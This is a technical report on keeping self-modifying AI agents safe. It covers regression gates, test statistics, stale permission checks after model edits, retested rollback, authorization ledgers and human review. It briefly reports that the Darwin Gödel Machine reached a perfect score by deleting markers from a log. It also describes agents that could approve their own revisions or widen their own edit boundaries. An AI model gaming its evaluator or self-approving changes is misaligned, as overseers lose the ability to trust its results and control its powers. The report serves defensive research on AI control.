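The regression rate is the share of previously passing tasks that fail with the candidate revision. AgentDevel adopts a candidate if it causes few regressions and its fixes mostly match its stated purpose. Otherwise, AgentDevel discards the candidate and keeps the current version. There is no fixed threshold, so each team has to decide how many regressions it will tolerate.

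These are some of the decisions on StableToolBench, a test of tool use:

| Round | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accept |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | Accept |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Reject |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | Reject |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Accept |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | Reject |

Round 3 fixed more tasks than any other round, and a rule based on the total would have accepted it. Over the 11 rounds, the eight accepted versions fixed 142 tasks and broke 25.

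Zhang also ran the process without the gate on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The share of working tasks that broke rose from 3.1 to 14.8 per cent, but the final score on held-out tasks was slightly higher, at 35.0 compared with 34.2 with the gate. So the gate prevented many regressions on the development tasks but didn't improve the held-out score.

AgentDevel uses the same tasks to write its patches and check for regressions, which makes overfitting more likely. With the gate, the final WebArena agent passed 78.5 per cent of the development tasks, more than twice its held-out score. The regression rate is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks outside the development set each release broke.

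Some flips also happen by chance, because an agent's results vary between runs. A team can estimate how often by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a revised agent attempts 30 independent tasks that the old version reliably solved, and it solves them all. If *r* is its true regression rate on tasks of this kind, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *r*)³⁰. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

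*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true rate could therefore be nearly 10 per cent. For a shop that handles 20,000 refunds, that would allow up to about 1,900 new failures. A larger test gives a tighter limit:

| Tasks tested, with no regressions | Highest regression rate at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

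HarnessFix's Terminal-Bench validation set probably had about three previously solved tasks, so passing all of them would have been weak evidence that a revision caused no regressions.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Thirty versions of the same refund request provide much less information than 30 different requests. The calculation also assumes that only one revision is tested. A revision that breaks 10 per cent of tasks has about a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30, but if a search proposes 20 such revisions, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will pass. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, each revision would have to pass 57 tasks instead of 30. Alternatively, the team can test only the final choice on a fresh set of tasks.

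Small test sets are therefore good for catching revisions that break many cases, but they can't rule out a rare, expensive failure. If the shop can tolerate only one wrong payment in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the claim that a revision meets that standard, and a limit in the payment code would be cheaper.

### Proving that a change is useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would rewrite itself only after a proof. It begins with some way of acting in the world and a second component that searches for proofs. The search produces pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine's code and an attempted proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine makes the change only if it can prove that:

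*U*(rewrite now) > *U*(keep the current code)

Here *U* is the expected total of future rewards, accounting for the resources used in computing. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for a better rewrite later, so the machine won't make a small improvement if waiting has a higher *U*. A rewrite can replace any part of the machine's code, including the part that searches for proofs.

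To make such a proof possible, the machine starts with axioms that formally describe its hardware, its initial program, the value of each outcome and what is known about its environment. Schmidhuber acknowledges that any such set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power, the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove.

An agent built on a language model runs into practical obstacles much sooner. Its base model is a fixed calculation, so someone with the weights could in principle describe it in axioms, but many developers don't have the weights. Even with them, the proof would have to derive the model's behaviour in every possible conversation from billions of weights. Developers would also need axioms for how customers and websites respond, and a formula for the value of everything the agent might do.

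For a small part of the harness such as the refund guard, a solver could still check that a revised version never allows a payment, of any amount, that the old one would have blocked. This would rule out one kind of harm, though it wouldn't show that the revision is useful. A team could automatically accept revisions that pass this check and test the others more thoroughly.

According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if programs can be of any kind and proposals can adapt to the gate. Limits on running time and the number of proposals make a complete check possible, but only for the score measured within those limits. In practice a gate will therefore make mistakes, and for safety it is usually better to reject some good revisions than to accept bad ones.

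### A permission check that went out of date

A revision can also pass every relevant test and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that needed permission to act, covering login sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent. Language models repeatedly edited the programs, usually to reduce their running costs, with instructions to keep every permission rule. The test environment independently recorded unauthorised actions. A program counted as fully correct only if it also completed the permitted work, so one that refused every request would fail.

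In the central example, the original program checks permission before every action. An edited version stores the result and checks again only if the version number on its permission token has changed. This saves work, because a full check takes 12 units and reading the version number takes one. The edited version is correct as long as every permission change also changes the version number.

The service then introduces delegated permission, so that the agent's right to act depends on someone else's. In a shop, the agent might be allowed to pay refunds on behalf of a manager:

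| Event | Token version | Original program | Edited program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refund request | 1 | Checks permission and pays | Checks permission, stores the answer and pays |
| Second refund request | 1 | Checks again and pays | Sees the same version and pays |
| The shop withdraws the manager's authority | 1 | – | – |
| Third refund request | 1 | Checks again and refuses | Sees the same version and pays |

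The edited program stayed the same between the second and third requests, but it became unsafe because the service changed. No earlier test could have revealed this, since delegated permission didn't exist yet.

To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had three models edit programs for four rounds, with full testing, and then introduced either delegated permission or a similar rule about classified resources. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original programs.

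### Retesting the version that runs

The new tests then exposed the problem, and the editors could usually fix it quickly. Whether the fix took effect depended on how the system chose which program to run. Systems with an archive often choose by stored scores, and the unsafe programs had earned high scores under the old rules.

An archive system makes two choices in each round: which program to edit next and which to run. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rechecking each choice under the new rules, using 72 editing histories:

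| Rechecks the program to edit | Rechecks the program to run | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 32 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 32 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 72 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 72 |

Rechecking only the program chosen for editing did not change what ran. Rechecking the program chosen to run solved the problem on these tests, even when the system was still editing an unsafe program. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, two of the 72 programs in the third row were unsafe, and none in the fourth row were.

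The researchers then repeated the test with parts of two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories (coincidentally the same number as in the other experiment), the old scores kept the same unsafe program in use until the experiment ended after 100 rounds, even though the archive contained a correct program. In one of these histories, the search had written the unsafe program in round 3 and correct ones in rounds 9 and 13. The program from round 3 would have scored zero under the new rules, but its old score still ranked it highest. When the system updated its scores, it immediately switched to the program from round 13 without writing new code.

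In a comparison over 60 rounds, updating the scores reduced the number of unsafe programs from 22 to 0 on the original tests, and from 25 to 3 on the tests with new combinations. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate permission for each request but only one version number for all of them. When permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old permission for request B look current. The original tests never mixed requests in that way. Retesting can therefore catch only the failures that the tests cover, but in this experiment rerunning the existing tests would have prevented most of the harm.

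### When every candidate fails

In each of these experiments, the editor usually proposed two new programs per round. The validation gate first finds which of three programs pass the current tests:

Aₜ = { w ∈ {wₜ₋₁, uₜ⁽¹⁾, uₜ⁽²⁾} : Passₜ(w) = 1 }

Here wₜ₋₁ is the program now in use, uₜ⁽¹⁾ and uₜ⁽²⁾ are the new proposals, and Passₜ(w) is 1 if program *w* passes the tests in round *t*. A common rule then decides what runs next:

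- wₜ = select(Aₜ), if at least one program passes;
- wₜ = wₜ₋₁, if none does.

The function "select" picks one of the passing programs, for example the cheapest. The second line, which Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule, rejects untested changes. But if the program in use has also failed, the rule keeps it even though it is known to be faulty.

In a test where the permission rules did not change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 unsafe programs. Both proposals failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while returning to the original program restored safety in all of them. In a longer experiment with 198 histories, every unsafe program in use after full testing began was there because the current program and both proposals had failed and the system kept the current one. Nearly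 all of these cases came from Qwen3 Coder, the weakest of the three editors at repairing its mistakes.

When no revision passes, the safer choices are to return to the original program, search the archive for an earlier version that passes the current tests, or stop the agent until it has a version that passes. The system shouldn't simply return to the last version that passed the tests used at the time, because after the permission rules changed, 20 of 72 such versions were unsafe and another 15 had other faults. In a further test, a new rule made every archived program wrong, including the original, so stopping was the only safe option. The editors repaired 23 of the 24 programs in one round and the other in two.

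The choice of which program to edit affects how quickly a model finds a repair. Three other editing models worked for six rounds on 42 unsafe programs from earlier runs. Fourteen programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current program, compared with one when they edited the original. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of them either way. A plausible explanation is that weak editors are better at making a correct program cheaper than at finding the fault in a broken one.

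### What do the safeguards cost?

In the main experiment, the models edited correct programs for 12 rounds, producing 288 histories for each method. The last column shows how much less each final program cost to run than the original:

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Cost saved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9 |
| Edit the original program | 10 | 269 | 47.9 |
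| Guard that blocks unauthorised actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9 |
| Return to an earlier version that passes now | 0 | 288 | 43.5 |
| Full tests from the first round | 0 | 288 | 43.4 |

The largest saving is misleading, since some of those programs cost less only because they skipped necessary checks. The guard stopped every unauthorised action, but it couldn't repair programs that failed to do permitted work. Only retested rollback and full testing left every program correct, and they still cut costs by more than 40 per cent.

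These savings leave out the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch, testing cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost over the 12 rounds, including testing, was lower than the original's by about 35 per cent with retested rollback and 37 per cent with full testing. A shop that revises its agent after every few refunds would therefore lose money on thorough tests, while one that uses each version for weeks could easily afford them.

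The results come from small programs with clear rules, a correct starting version and tests that judged every action accurately. A general agent rarely has any of these. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, for example, returning to the bare harness would have restored an agent that solved 2 of 40 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried their methods on simulated airline and shop conversations. After a customer withdrew consent, the edited agents sometimes still proposed the forbidden action, but no more often than unedited agents did. The study shows how an unsafe revision can stay in use, but not how often this happens in ordinary agents.

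### Limits that a revision can't change

Tests can miss a fault, so it also matters how much a faulty revision can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that approval of an agent applies to its configuration at the time. If a browser agent then installs an extension that can read login cookies, it has powers that nobody approved. The paper suggests asking for approval again after any significant change in what the agent can do. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that writing a new tool should never by itself give an agent the right to use it.

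Copying an agent creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent may spend 100 and a search produces two good successors. If each inherits the same permission, the two together can spend 200, although neither exceeds its own limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, prevent this with a ledger that the agents can't edit. Every payment or other protected action has to pass through a broker, which checks the ledger first. The basic rule is:

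sum of the successors' budgets ≤ predecessor's budget − amount already spent

If the shop gives its agent 1,000 for refunds and the agent pays out 600, its successors can spend at most 400 in total. Returning to the original version doesn't restore the 1,000, because the ledger treats the restored program as a new successor. A larger budget requires a new grant from outside. The ledger withdraws the old version's authority in the same step that activates the new one, so a crash can't leave both running.

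The ledger also rejects any approval from a party that the proposer controls, so an agent can't approve its own revision or start several reviewers and count their votes. Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold under ten assumptions. The Gödel machine needs this kind of proof but can rarely find one. Zhu and Wang's proof is possible because it covers a small, fixed ledger rather than the agent's behaviour.

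All of this depends on those assumptions, especially that no payment can bypass the broker. In tests, the prototype gave the expected answer in all 64 runs of 32 authorisation decisions, and it also worked with one modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it doesn't verify who is sending a request, which a real system would have to do. A grant can also limit the kind of action, its destination and its purpose, but the broker enforces only the limits the grant specifies, so if a grant allows refunds to any customer, an agent with 400 left can still refund the wrong customer.

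The evaluator needs the same protection. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. The logs need protection too because the Darwin Gödel Machine got its perfect score by removing markers from a log. Xu also kept the reference answers and grading tests out of the environment until the agent had finished, so that it couldn't read them.

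Strict limits sometimes block a necessary fix, such as when a coding agent is allowed to edit only one folder but the bug is in another. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) considers three responses: forbid the edit, have the agent ask a person or another agent for permission, or let it extend its own boundary and record why. The third response is the fastest, but recording the reason doesn't prevent a bad edit. That may be acceptable for a file that a developer can restore, but not for the refund limit.

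### How much can people review?

A person who spent 15 minutes on each version would need 20 hours to review the 80 that one search can produce. Skimming would be faster, but the reviewer could easily miss a change like the stored permission. In one failed program, the faulty line compared two stored values instead of fetching the current value.

A person could review only the version that is about to be used, after it has passed the automatic checks. Most versions don't need human review because they never leave the sandbox and serve only as material for later edits. AgentDevel makes this easier because it produces one candidate per round, with a stated purpose and a list of the tasks the candidate breaks. On StableToolBench, this would have meant eight reviews. Zhang mentions human review only as future work, so there is no evidence yet of how many faults it would catch.

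A person should review some changes however well they score, particularly changes to permissions, guards, logs or the evaluator. A program can flag these by checking which files a patch edits, although it may miss a change elsewhere that has the same effect. For other changes, reviewers can probably help more by improving the tests, which the system can apply to every later version.

A careful reviewer would have been right to approve the stored permission, because it was correct under the rules at the time. It would have helped to attach a note saying that the patch relies on the version number changing whenever permission does. Whoever later introduced delegated permission could then have found the note and retested the agent before turning on the new rule.
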